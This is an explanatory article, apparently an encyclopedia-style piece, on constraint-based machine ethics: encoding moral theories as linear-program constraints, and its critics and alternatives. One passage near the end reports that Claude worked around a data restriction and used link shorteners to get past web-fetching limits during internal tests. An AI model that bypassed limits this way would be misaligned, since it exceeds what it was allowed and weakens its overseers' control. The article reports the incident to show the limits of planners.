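# Limits and criticisms of Samer Nashed's constraint-based machine ethics

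## How the constraint approach works and why its authors chose it

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines whose behavior meets moral requirements. In one method, the constraint approach, people describe a machine's task in one model and the moral requirements in another. A planning program then searches for the best way to do the task among only those plans that meet the requirements. Samer Nashed, Justin Svegliato and Shlomo Zilberstein, computer scientists then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposed the approach in a series of papers in 2020 and 2021.

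Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein first presented the idea in a two-page paper, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020). They set it out in full in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), which won a Distinguished Paper Award at AAAI, one of the main artificial intelligence conferences. Svegliato is first author of both papers. Nashed is first author of a companion paper, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021). A moral community is the set of agents whose interests count in a decision.

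Most of Nashed's work is in robotics rather than ethics. According to his curriculum vitae, he received his doctorate at Amherst in 2023 with a thesis on how robots map their surroundings and locate themselves in them, and became a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal that November. He works there with the roboticist Liam Paull at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute, according to his homepage. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025), on how robots track objects that come and go, still listed those affiliations in July 2025. He has continued the ethical work on the side, and his *Selected Publications* includes a 2024 extension to machines that cannot observe their whole situation.

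### The task model

The task is usually a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. In the 2021 paper's example, a self-driving car has to cross a small city. Each state is a situation the car can be in, either at a certain junction or on a certain road at a certain speed with light or heavy pedestrian traffic. The actions are turning onto a road, accelerating to a speed, cruising and staying put. A transition function T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The outcome of a turn is uncertain because the car finds out how busy a road is only after turning onto it (light traffic with probability 0.8, heavy with 0.2). A reward function R scores each step, here by how long it takes, so a faster trip scores higher. The function d gives the probability of starting in each state.

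A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its value in a state is the expected total reward for following it from there, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. The goal of ordinary planning is to find the policy with the highest value.

One standard way to find that policy is to work with occupancy measures instead of policies. The occupancy measure μ(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a policy takes some action in some state with certainty at the first step, with probability 0.5 at the third, and never otherwise. The occupancy is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.81, or 1.405. Dividing an action's occupancy by the total occupancy of its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there,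 so the policy can be recovered from the full table of occupancies. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its occupancies, which makes the search a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely.

### Adding the moral test

People add an ethical context and a moral principle to the task model. The ethical context contains the information needed for a moral judgement, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle, written ρ, is a function that labels a policy moral or immoral in that context. Svegliato and colleagues call the combination of all three an ethically compliant autonomous system. Its objective is to maximise the value of its policy π, subject to ρ(π) being true.

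In the linear program, the moral principle becomes one more constraint, c(μ), on the occupancies:

```
maximise    Σ_s Σ_a μ(s,a) Σ_s' T(s,a,s') R(s,a,s')

subject to  Σ_a μ(s',a) = d(s') + γ Σ_s Σ_a T(s,a,s') μ(s,a)   for every state s'
            μ(s,a) ≥ 0                                          for every s and a
            c(μ)
```

The first constraint requires the discounted visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from everywhere else. (Both papers print the top line without the factor T, though a weighted average over next states needs it.) Everything except the last line is the textbook program for the task alone. Changing the moral theory means replacing c(μ) and its context while leaving the map of the city unchanged.

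The price of morality is the largest loss of task value, over all states, that comes from obeying the moral principle: ψ = ‖V<sup>moral</sup> − V<sup>amoral</sup>‖<sub>∞</sub>, where V<sup>moral</sup> and V<sup>amoral</sup> are the value functions of the best policies with and without the moral constraint. A system is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle. If none does, the program has no solution, and Svegliato and colleagues advise the developers to reconsider the system's moral implications, and perhaps to enlarge the task model or adjust the ethical context if that seems safe.

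### Three moral theories as constraints

The 2021 paper works out three frameworks, each a deliberately simplified version of a theory from moral philosophy.

Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because a divine entity commands or forbids it. In the framework, people supply a set of forbidden states, and a policy passes only if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one. For the car, the set contains every state of driving above the speed limit and, in a stricter version, driving at the limit among heavy pedestrian traffic. Formally, T(s,a,f) μ(s,a) must be zero for every state s, action a and forbidden state f, so any action that could lead to a forbidden state must have zero occupancy.

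The theory of prima facie duties, which the philosopher W. D. Ross set out in 1930, recognises several basic duties that can conflict, none of them absolute. In the constraint approach, people supply the duties, a penalty for neglecting each duty in each state, and a tolerance τ. A policy passes if its expected total penalty, summed over all duties and all steps, is at most τ. The car neglects its duty of smooth operation by driving under the speed limit in light traffic. It neglects its duty of careful operation by speeding, or by driving at the limit in heavy traffic, and this carries the higher penalty. In the short 2020 paper, a robot crossing a library under the same framework had duties to keep quiet and to keep its distance from people, so it took a longer path to its goal.

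Virtue ethics judges an act by whether a virtuous person would characteristically do it in a similar situation. People supply recordings of a moral exemplar, each a sequence of states and actions, and the policy may take an action in a state only if the exemplar took that action in that same state in some recording. All other state-action pairs get zero occupancy. Because the constraint checks each pair separately, a policy may combine steps from different recordings into a route the exemplar never drove. One set of recordings for the car shows a driver who drives at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. Another shows a driver who avoids highways and the areas around a school and a college.

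All three tests are linear in the occupancies, so the whole problem stays a linear program. Utilitarianism would have a policy maximise the well-being of everyone affected, and Kantian ethics would have it pass a test of universalisation. These can require nonlinear constraints, and the 2021 paper left both theories to future work.

The moral principles as defined differ slightly from the constraints that the computer enforces, although Svegliato and colleagues treat them as equivalent. The definition of the forbidden-state test covers every state in the model, including states that the policy never reaches. The constraint multiplies by occupancy, so it has no effect on those unreached states. If every available action in one corner of the city risks a forbidden state, then by the definition no policy is moral, not even one that always keeps the car on the other side of town. The program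 accepts that policy, which seems the better verdict. The program is also more lenient than the definition about duties, and that leniency is harder to defend. The definition adds up penalties at full weight, whereas occupancies include the discount factor, so the program counts later violations for less. If γ is 0.95, a penalty of 10 that falls twenty steps into the journey enters the constraint as about 3.6, which is under a tolerance of 4. A discount factor close to 1 keeps this gap small, but a developer who chose γ with travel times in mind has also, perhaps without noticing, chosen how much a later wrong matters.

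### One choice, worked through

A car chooses once between driving fast, which takes 1 minute and incurs a penalty of 10 for neglected duties, and driving slowly, which takes 3 minutes and incurs no penalty. With only one step there is nothing to discount, so the occupancy of each action is its probability, p for fast and 1 − p for slow.

Without the moral constraint, the car always drives fast and takes 1 minute. If it drives fast with probability p, the expected penalty is 10p, so a tolerance of 4 requires 10p ≤ 4, and p can be at most 0.4. Average travel time is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3, which falls as p rises. The best moral policy therefore drives fast with probability 0.4 and takes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 minutes on average. The price of morality is 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 minutes.

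If the developers forbid fast driving, as under divine command theory, the car always takes 3 minutes and the price of morality rises to 2. The virtue framework gives the same result if the exemplar always drove slowly here, but the price is zero if even one recording shows the exemplar driving fast. The system is realizable in each of these versions because each permits at least one of the two speeds. Under the duties framework, it would stop being realizable if slow driving also carried a penalty of, say, 5, since every mixture of the two actions would then incur an expected penalty of at least 5, above the tolerance of 4.

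The coin-flipping is typical, not an artefact of the toy numbers. Without a moral constraint, a Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance. A limit on expected penalties removes that guarantee, because the best policy may have to mix two options when one alone would exceed the limit and the other would leave some of the tolerance unused. In the 2021 simulations, the car with a tolerance also chose at random between normal and high speed on the first road of its route in light traffic.

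### The case against the alternatives

Svegliato and colleagues proposed the constraint approach in 2020 in response to what they described as the prevailing practice, which is to adjust a planner's rewards until it behaves acceptably, for example by deducting points for speeding near pedestrians. They argued that the effects of this practice are unpredictable, because a small change to the objective of a complex model can produce a large change in behaviour. They also objected that a single reward function covering both travel time and moral requirements has to convert one into the other, although the two have no common measure. Developers then make moral judgements implicitly when they choose the size of a penalty.

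The one-choice example supports the first complaint. Suppose the developers drop the constraint and instead count each point of penalty as w extra minutes. Fast driving then counts as 1 + 10w minutes and slow driving as 3, and the two are equal at w = 0.2. At w = 0.19 the car always drives fast and incurs a penalty of 10 every time, while at 0.21 it always drives slowly. No weight makes the 40 per cent mixture the single best policy, so a developer who wants "an expected penalty of at most 4" can state that as a constraint but cannot reliably get it by tuning w. A small user study with planning and robotics experts also supports the complaint, since most of the policies built by changing rewards missed the specification.

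The second complaint is only partly right. Setting a tolerance spares the developers from choosing an exchange rate between penalty and time in advance, but the solution still implies one. Raising the tolerance from 4 to 5 shortens the average trip from 2.2 minutes to 2.0, so at the margin one more point of penalty saves 0.2 minutes, which is the same weight at which the reward-based car switched. People can inspect this rate once the solution has been computed. Within the duties framework, smooth and careful driving also share one penalty scale, so the planner will trade neglect of one for neglect of the other wherever that saves time. The forbidden-state framework needs no such conversion, but it treats each state as either forbidden or allowed, with no degrees in between.

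Other researchers had already tried to give machines explicit moral rules, and Svegliato and colleagues place their work in this top-down tradition. They contrast it with bottom-up methods, which learn ethical behaviour from rewards and penalties and which they say can lack stability or interpretability. Much of the top-down work uses formal logics of obligation or time, which they set aside as hard to use with increasingly complex systems. They respond in more detail to two rival approaches.

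The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor (2008) is a component that checks actions while the machine is running and classifies each as required, permitted or prohibited. Later researchers adapted the idea to elder care and physical safety. Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor is myopic because it considers only the immediate reaction at each time step. It could, for example, permit a car to turn onto a road where every next move is forbidden. Their own forbidden-state test also looks only one step ahead, but their program solves for the whole policy at once. Since the car must do something on that road, and every action available there must have zero occupancy, the policy cannot include the turn.

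Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz's planner for conflicting norms (2018) looks ahead, and Svegliato and colleagues knew of no other top-down method that did. They drew on it for their duties framework. Their first criticism is that it handles only norms and cannot represent theories such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. This was a small advantage for their own approach in 2021, when they had built neither of those themselves. Their stronger criticism is that Kasenberg and Scheutz give real-valued weights to both the task and the norms, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a norm. Take the single choice again, with a high weight of one minute per point of penalty. The total of time and penalty is 11 for fast driving and 3 for slow driving, so the car goes slowly. If the slow trip takes 12 minutes instead of 3, the same weight makes the car drive fast every time. Under a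 constraint with a tolerance of 4, it still drives fast no more than 40 per cent of the time, however long the slow trip becomes.

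## Learning moral values instead of writing them down

In the driving example, people chose every moral input: the forbidden speeds, the penalties for neglected duties, the tolerance and the exemplar's recordings. The main alternative is value learning, in which a machine infers what is good or permitted from people's behaviour, from their feedback or from rewards, so its designers do not have to write it down.

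### The case for learning

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) begins with the weaknesses of systems built on logical rules. One such system is a robot that checks whether an order would violate a principle before obeying it. The robot cannot reason about conditions its designers left out, and Abel and colleagues expected its principles to fail in situations nobody had foreseen. It also cannot seek more information when it is unsure what is right. The same criticisms apply to a list of forbidden states. Both 2021 papers on the constraint approach cite Abel and colleagues, but only to argue against formal logics.

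Abel and colleagues propose treating the right moral values as part of what the machine cannot observe directly. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the machine receives only indirect evidence about its state. The hidden part of the state includes the true ethical utility function, which scores actions by how good they are. The machine starts with probabilities over several candidate functions and updates them as evidence comes in. In such a model, an action's value depends on the information it brings as well as its reward, so asking a person what is right can be the best move.

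The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had earlier examined a machine that maximises the average of the candidate functions, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each. Learning changes that average, so the machine may avoid asking a question if it predicts that the answer would lead it away from its present objective. If the true function is instead a fixed hidden fact, an answer improves the machine's estimate without changing its objective.

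In Armstrong's toy problem, Cake or Death, a machine gives even odds to two hypotheses, that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is. The wrong act scores 0. Without asking a companion which is right, baking has an expected value of 0.5 and killing has 1.5. Asking carries no penalty and leads to the right act either way, for an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the machine asks.

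In Burning Room, a problem Abel and colleagues devised, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. It can ask, but asking lowers its reward by 0.5. In a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7, while the long route avoids the flames but leaves a small chance that the object burns. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but their figures support this only for some starting beliefs. The long route is worth 5.7 whatever the person prefers. Asking first is worth at most 5.2 if the person prefers the robot and 6.0 if the person prefers the object. At even odds, that averages at most 5.6, so the robot should take the long route without asking. Asking is best only if the robot starts out between about 63 and 97 per cent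 sure that the person prefers the object.

Asking stands in for richer ways of learning, such as inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary planning computes a policy from a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for it in 2000, expressed this as a set of linear inequalities requiring the observed action in each state to be worth at least as much as every alternative, counting everything that follows. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for simple reward functions under which the observed actions were worth much more than the alternatives. If the reward depends on general features, such as speed and the number of pedestrians,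 it can also be used to rank actions in places where the person never went.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts as if no machine were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) dropped that assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. In one example, the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But the robot would then infer that the person favors staples and make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead gives up 0.02 and makes one of each to teach the robot, it makes 50 of each and the total is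 51, the best the person can do. The game reduces to a single, very large partially observable Markov decision process. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

### What learning leaves for people to decide

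A value learner also depends on what people write down. Someone has to list the candidate utility functions and specify how each observation bears on them, and Abel and colleagues call this modelling critical. The machine cannot learn a moral consideration that is missing from every candidate, just as a constraint-based machine cannot follow a rule that nobody wrote. If the machine in Cake or Death cannot ask, it kills, because killing has an expected utility of 1.5 and baking a cake has 0.5. Killing is worth more under one hypothesis than cake is under the other, so the machine would kill whenever it gave the killing hypothesis more than a 25 per cent chance, whereas a constraint against killing would rule this out whatever the probabilities.

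Svegliato and colleagues did not test their complaint that learned ethics can be unstable or hard to interpret. Their user study compared constraints with rewards that experts adjusted by hand, not with learned values. Abel and colleagues supply some evidence for the complaint by describing a neural network that Marcello Guarini trained on moral dilemmas labelled permissible or impermissible. The network could classify new cases, but its verdicts were hard to explain and it was sensitive to the mix of examples. If one actor appeared more often than another in the training data, the network could learn different moral rules for the two. Abel and colleagues also list interpretability and computation as open problems for their own proposal. Solving their model exactly is intractable even over a limited number of steps, whereas the constraint approach needs only a linear program in its simpler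 frameworks.

The constraint approach leaves out moral learning mostly by design. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein regard human error in design as a significant source of ethical risk, and they prioritize a better interface for designers over larger data sets or smarter algorithms. The future work proposed in the two 2021 papers is richer frameworks and new solution methods, not moral learning. The approach's definitions still allow learning. A moral principle is any function that labels policies, so a team could learn the penalties for neglected duties from examples and keep the rest of the method. MedEthEx, a medical-ethics system from 2006, did something similar. People supplied the duties, and the program inferred from decided cases which duties should prevail over others.

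Another argument for written principles is the is-ought gap, the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. If most drivers pass a school at ten miles an hour over the limit, inverse reinforcement learning will tend to find a reward function under which speeding past schools is right. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore favours principles that moral philosophy has justified independently of anyone's behaviour. Such principles also make decisions easier to explain, because people can defend a decision by giving the reasons for the principle behind it. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon raise a more practical version of the worry in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a survey of methods that pursue several goals at once. They cite evidence from economics that the preferences people reveal can differ from the ones they really have,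 so a learner may copy choices that the person regrets.

These arguments are stronger against imitation than against learning in general. In Abel and colleagues' scheme, the machine can learn from a teacher's answers instead of a driver's habits, and a teacher who speeds can still say that speeding is wrong. But before any learning starts, the designers have to make a moral decision about whose answers count. Abel and colleagues suggest either one teacher who takes responsibility for the machine or some combination of everyone's preferences. Written principles raise the same difficulty. As Woodgate warns, a machine built on a single moral doctrine may impose it on people who disagree.

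### How close the virtue ethics framework comes

Virtue ethics is the framework in the constraint approach that comes closest to learning, and Svegliato and colleagues connect it with robots that learn from demonstrations. But the program only looks up the exemplar's recorded pairs of state and action. It doesn't infer why the exemplar slowed down near one school, so even a hundred recordings of careful driving there don't affect how it drives past another.

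The program permits no action in a state that the exemplar never visited, so it must also exclude every action that could lead to that state. Suppose the exemplar always met light traffic on a certain road. If turning onto that road carries a 0.2 chance of heavy traffic, the program must forbid the turn, because the exemplar never drove there in heavy traffic. Such gaps can easily remain after repeated demonstrations. If the exemplar drives a route of three roads ten times, and traffic varies independently, the chance that a given road never has heavy traffic is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. The chance that this happens on at least one of the three roads is about 29 per cent, and one such road is enough to rule out the route.

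The framework's formal definition covers even states the car never reaches, as does the one for forbidden states. If an exemplar never speeds, there are no recordings of them driving at high speed, so no policy is moral under the definition. The simulated car could drive only because the constraint that was enforced ignores states the car never reaches.

Inverse reinforcement learning would fill the gaps by inferring the exemplar's reasons and applying them to new roads, but it could infer the wrong reasons. For example, a driver who avoided the college may have been avoiding roadworks. The lookup may also bar a harmless road because the driver was avoiding roadworks, but it never permits an action that the exemplar did not take in that state. Anyone can check a permitted action by finding the recording.

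### Can a weighted reward guarantee ethical behaviour?

Nashed and colleagues make the stronger claim that some learning systems "ultimately cannot produce guarantees" because they mix reward for the task with reward for ethical conduct. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove that such systems can. They use a task reward and two moral rewards, one that penalises breaking norms and one that rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if it does as well as possible on both moral rewards. The machine learns from a single sum, the task reward plus w times the moral rewards. If the model is finite and at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight w for which every optimal policy is ethical and does the task as well as any ethical policy can.

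The proof uses the fact that a finite model has finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical policy among them falls short on the moral score by some fixed amount, and a large enough weight on that score makes the shortfall outweigh whatever the policy gains on the task. Because there are finitely many of these policies, the largest weight needed for any one of them works for all of them.

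Their test case is a small game in which a robot finds rubbish in its path. The robot can shove the rubbish aside without regard for another robot nearby, take care not to hit it, or push the rubbish into a wastebasket.

| Policy | Task score | Moral score | Weights at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shove the rubbish aside | 4.67 | −5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the other robot | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
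| Use the wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.7 and above |

With the weight at 0.71, a standard learning algorithm settled on the wastebasket in fewer than 1,500 rounds.

So Nashed and colleagues overstate the point. In the one-choice driving example, too, any weight above 0.2 secures full compliance. But no weight can hold the car to the 40 per cent mixture, because even at a weight of exactly 0.2 that mixture only ties with every other.

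Deschamps and colleagues note that with a weighted sum, there is always an optimal policy without randomness, and some compromises between the goals are not optimal at any weight. One remedy is to choose at random between fixed policies at the start of each run. A car could then drive fast on 40 per cent of its trips, but someone would first have to derive that percentage from the tolerance, which is the calculation the constraint approach performs. The guarantee covers only the average penalty of 4, since the penalty on any single trip is either 10 or 0. Deschamps and colleagues also caution that random choice may be ethically questionable in fields such as medicine.

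A weight that guarantees compliance in one task also may not do so in another. When the slow trip grows from 3 minutes to 12, the weight needed for full compliance rises from 0.2 to 1.1, whereas a constraint needs no adjustment. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give an algorithm for computing the smallest sufficient weight. But it requires the model, and it works by finding the policies that are optimal at different weights, including the ethical policy that the machine is supposed to learn afterwards. In any case, the machine learns how to act on moral rewards that people have already written.

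### Learning to act on written principles

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, also have people supply the moral theories, but they use several at once. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that it is correct. Averaging the rewards by credence recreates the problem in Cake or Death, where the hypothesis with the larger number determines the choice, and there is no agreed unit for comparing a utilitarian score with a score for keeping one's duties. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use voting to choose actions. In one scheme, each theory has a budget of votes and a separate learner trained to use it well. In another, they rescale the theories' preferences to the same variance before adding them up, which would turn the even-odds choice between baking and killing into a tie. In simple simulated dilemmas, they found that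 dividing credence among theories can curb the extreme behaviour that a single theory produces. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker and colleagues, 2025) weighs theories against each other in a planner. For the constraint approach, Svegliato and colleagues suggest only that a policy could be required to satisfy several frameworks at once, which would give every theory a veto, however doubtful the theory is.

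Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn their values through training guided by written principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and leaves the model to judge how to apply them, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Training has to instil both the values and the prohibitions, and it does not do so reliably. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A constraint planner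 rejects any plan that would break a restriction according to its model of the world. But it would catch the link-shortening trick only if someone had specified in that model that a short link can lead to a blocked page, and nobody can list every state of the open web with its transition probabilities.

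## What people must supply in advance: the moral theory and the model

Even in a small city, people must give a constraint planner a moral theory it can compute with and a model of how the world responds to its actions before it can run. Somebody types in the theory as a set of entries. For example, the sample code on the npm page for *morality*, the library that Svegliato and colleagues released with their method, sets up a small grid world and forbids three squares by number (0, 4 and 10). The code does not record why those squares are forbidden.

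### Writing the theory

Svegliato and colleagues accept that their simplified frameworks may not capture every nuance of the theories behind them. Ross, for example, thought that no general rule settles conflicts between duties, so people have to judge each case as it comes. The duties framework replaces that judgement with a table of penalties written before the car starts driving.

In the ethics statement at the end of their AAAI paper, they write that an ethically compliant autonomous system is not guaranteed to comply perfectly in the real world, because its quality depends on the accuracy of its task model, framework and ethical context. They also tell developers not to choose a system because it is easy to implement.

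Their user study tested whether people can turn moral requirements into a form the planner can use. Seven planning and robotics experts, who had experience with Markov decision processes but not with ethics, each completed two tasks in random order. For both tasks, they received a finished model of the city and the same requirements for a car driving to an office. The car could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. In one task the experts enforced the requirements by changing the rewards, and in the other by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance of the duties framework.

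Every policy built with the framework was as fast as the requirements allowed and had exactly one violation, averaged over ten simulated trips. Most of the reward-based policies either broke the limit to save time or stayed below it and arrived later than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the framework and 45 minutes with rewards.

Seven people is a small sample, and the task suited the framework because "at most once on average" is already a tolerance. A requirement of "never" fits less well because penalties in the framework are finite. A penalty of 1,000 with a tolerance of 1 still permits a one-in-a-thousand chance of the forbidden act. The policies met that requirement anyway, presumably because using the tolerance on milder violations saved more time.

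A bigger limitation is that the experts received the requirements instead of choosing them. The study is decent evidence that a constraint is easier to write correctly than a reward once somebody has decided what the car may do. It did not test whether the experts would have chosen sensible requirements themselves, for example by deciding whether one violation per trip is acceptable, or whether it matters that the violation happens outside a school.

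### Whose interests count

Writing a moral theory also means deciding who belongs to the moral community. Nashed and colleagues argue that every ethical framework defines this community, even if it never lists the members. A duty to stay in lane protects passengers and other motorists, but by itself it may neglect cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers. Nashed and colleagues expect developers to forget fewer people if the framework makes them list everyone, though they did not test this.

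Their companion paper adds three frameworks that need such a list, modelled on act utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and John Rawls's veil of ignorance. For each other agent, the developer supplies a set of states and a value function that gives how well off the agent is in each state. The utilitarian and Golden Rule frameworks also need two functions that connect the machine to the other agents. The correspondence function p<sub>i</sub>(s, s<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that agent i is in state s<sub>i</sub> when the machine is in state s. The impact function f<sub>i</sub>(s, s', s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>') is the probability that the machine's move from s to s' takes agent i from s<sub>i</sub> to s<sub>i</sub>'. Together with the transition function, they give the value that agent i can expect after the machine takes action a:

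```
V_i(s,a) = Σ_si p_i(s,si) Σ_s' T(s,a,s') Σ_si' f_i(s,s',si,si') V_i(si')
```

The utilitarian planner may take an action only if the total of these values over all agents is within a tolerance of the best total available. The Golden Rule planner may take an action only if it lowers no agent's expected value by more than the tolerance.

Nashed and colleagues tested the frameworks on a simulated road where two lanes merge into one. A car with the right of way can continue or let a car from the other lane go first. Drivers receive a penalty of 1 for each time step they wait, and without a moral constraint the car with the right of way always continues.

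Suppose the only other driver has a value of −2 now, which would rise to 0 if the car gives way and fall to −3 if it continues. Continuing lowers that driver's value by 1, so the Golden Rule forbids it at any tolerance below 1. It also leaves the total 3 below the best available, which is 0, so the utilitarian test forbids it at any tolerance below 3. If the impact function instead made every next state equally likely, both actions would appear to leave the driver equally well off. The utilitarian test would then permit either one even at a tolerance of zero, and the car would continue because that is faster.

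Nashed and colleagues found the same thing when they replaced each function with an uninformative version that spreads probability evenly:

| Moral principle | Uninformative function | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Impact | Always continues, at every tolerance |
| Act utilitarianism | Correspondence | Gives way in some states below a tolerance of 23.43, then always continues |
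| Golden Rule | Impact | Always continues, at every tolerance |
| Golden Rule | Correspondence | No policy below a tolerance of 60, then always continues |

When both functions were uninformative, both planners always continued. When the functions were intact, the utilitarian planner always gave way at low tolerances, and the Golden Rule planner found a policy at every tolerance.

Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. If the Golden Rule planner finds no policy, the developers know something is wrong. But a utilitarian planner with a useless impact function still returns a policy that passes its moral test, and the car drives exactly as it would with no ethics at all. The experiment covers only complete ignorance, so it doesn't show how accurate the functions have to be. Nashed and colleagues leave that question to future research on standards.

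The functions are also large. In the version with two positions in each lane, a car has 72 possible states, based on whether it is moving, its lane, its position and the number of cars still waiting in each lane. An impact function depends on four such states, so a full table would have 72<sup>4</sup>, or about 27 million, entries for each of the other cars. Developers can avoid most of this work by using simple rules, such as moving every car in the lane up one place when the car ahead merges. A rule like that would be harder to find for a pedestrian, who might wait, step back or run.

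### When the model is wrong

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) compares research on ethical planning with research on fairness in predictive systems. It says the "most important and most fallible assumption" of sequential decision making is that the model is faithful enough to the real world. A policy can be optimal and satisfy every constraint within its model but still do harm in the real world.

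For example, a policy might be to drive at the speed limit on a certain road whatever the traffic, with a penalty of 10 if the traffic is heavy. If the model gives heavy traffic a probability of 0.2, the expected penalty is 2, which just meets a tolerance of 2. If traffic on that road is actually heavy 40 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 4, twice the tolerance, but the program still approves the policy.

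The forbidden-state test passes only actions with zero chance of reaching a forbidden state, but few real actions meet that standard, because brakes fail and speedometers misread. A developer who includes all these small probabilities in the model may find that no action passes, so in practice the test depends on someone rounding them down to zero.

A model can also leave things out. In the 2023 paper's main example, a power company sets prices and decides which neighbourhoods lose supply in a shortage. If the model has only a low and a high price, customers may pay the high price when a medium one would have been best. If it groups neighbourhoods together, some homes may lose power unnecessarily. A more detailed model could avoid these problems, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state factors, the separate facts that make up a state. Each yes-or-no factor doubles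 the number of states, so ten multiply it by 1,024.

Ethics makes this worse because ethical judgments often depend on facts that the task doesn't require. The company can balance its load without knowing which neighbourhoods have backup generators, but it needs to know this to judge how much harm a blackout would do. An accurate model isn't enough either. A neighbourhood may really be more likely to suffer shortages because its infrastructure has been neglected for years, and that neglect may follow racial lines. A planner with the correct probabilities could then keep cutting power to the same people.

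Nashed and colleagues still prefer constraints to adjusted rewards, partly because writing a constraint makes moral assumptions explicit. But they concede that writing the right constraints is about as hard as choosing a definition of fairness, where no option is clearly best. They also think developers can hardly find a model's shortcomings without deploying a machine in the real world, which is expensive and often unsafe. Simulation helps a little, since developers can run a policy under several transition functions and see how badly it does. Nashed and colleagues describe researchers as "almost completely in the dark" about how ethical planners affect the world outside their models.

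One reason is that in 2023 they knew of no ethical decision-making system in real-world operation. Later work gives no clear sign that this has changed. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* tested its planner on a case from the machine ethics literature about whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) put ethical rules on a real robot, but as a proof of concept, and they describe implementing and testing such rules as largely unexplored. Methods for evaluating these systems are also unfinished. According to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), the American military research agency DARPA was funding a programme to create benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethical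 difficulties.

### Consulting people and recording assumptions

Svegliato, Nashed and their colleagues respond to much of this by proposing to involve more people. Svegliato and colleagues ask developers to seek continual feedback from a range of stakeholders in as many situations as possible. Nashed and colleagues want developers to meet the people a system will affect, perhaps with social scientists mediating, and doubt that crowdsourcing can replace those meetings. They consider even the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, too general to settle what a particular system should do.

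Consulting stakeholders is sensible, but it is not part of the method. The linear program works the same way whether or not anyone was consulted, and the 2023 paper concedes that developers of such models don't generally engage the full range of stakeholders. Consultation can also leave people in disagreement, and then someone must still decide whose answers count.

Their other answer is documentation. If a car's ethical framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife, Svegliato and colleagues want the owner's manual to disclose it. Nashed and colleagues extend this to the choices made before anyone writes code. An automated meal planner might optimise nutrition perfectly and still ignore allergies, religious restrictions, cost and whether the user has children to feed. They argue that a framework that is simplified or leaves its moral community implicit may be acceptable if developers clearly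 state its assumptions and shortcomings. Disclosure makes omissions easier to criticise, but only those the developers have noticed. It also shifts some of the work to the owner, who must watch for the wildlife that the car's framework ignores.

### Planning with less knowledge

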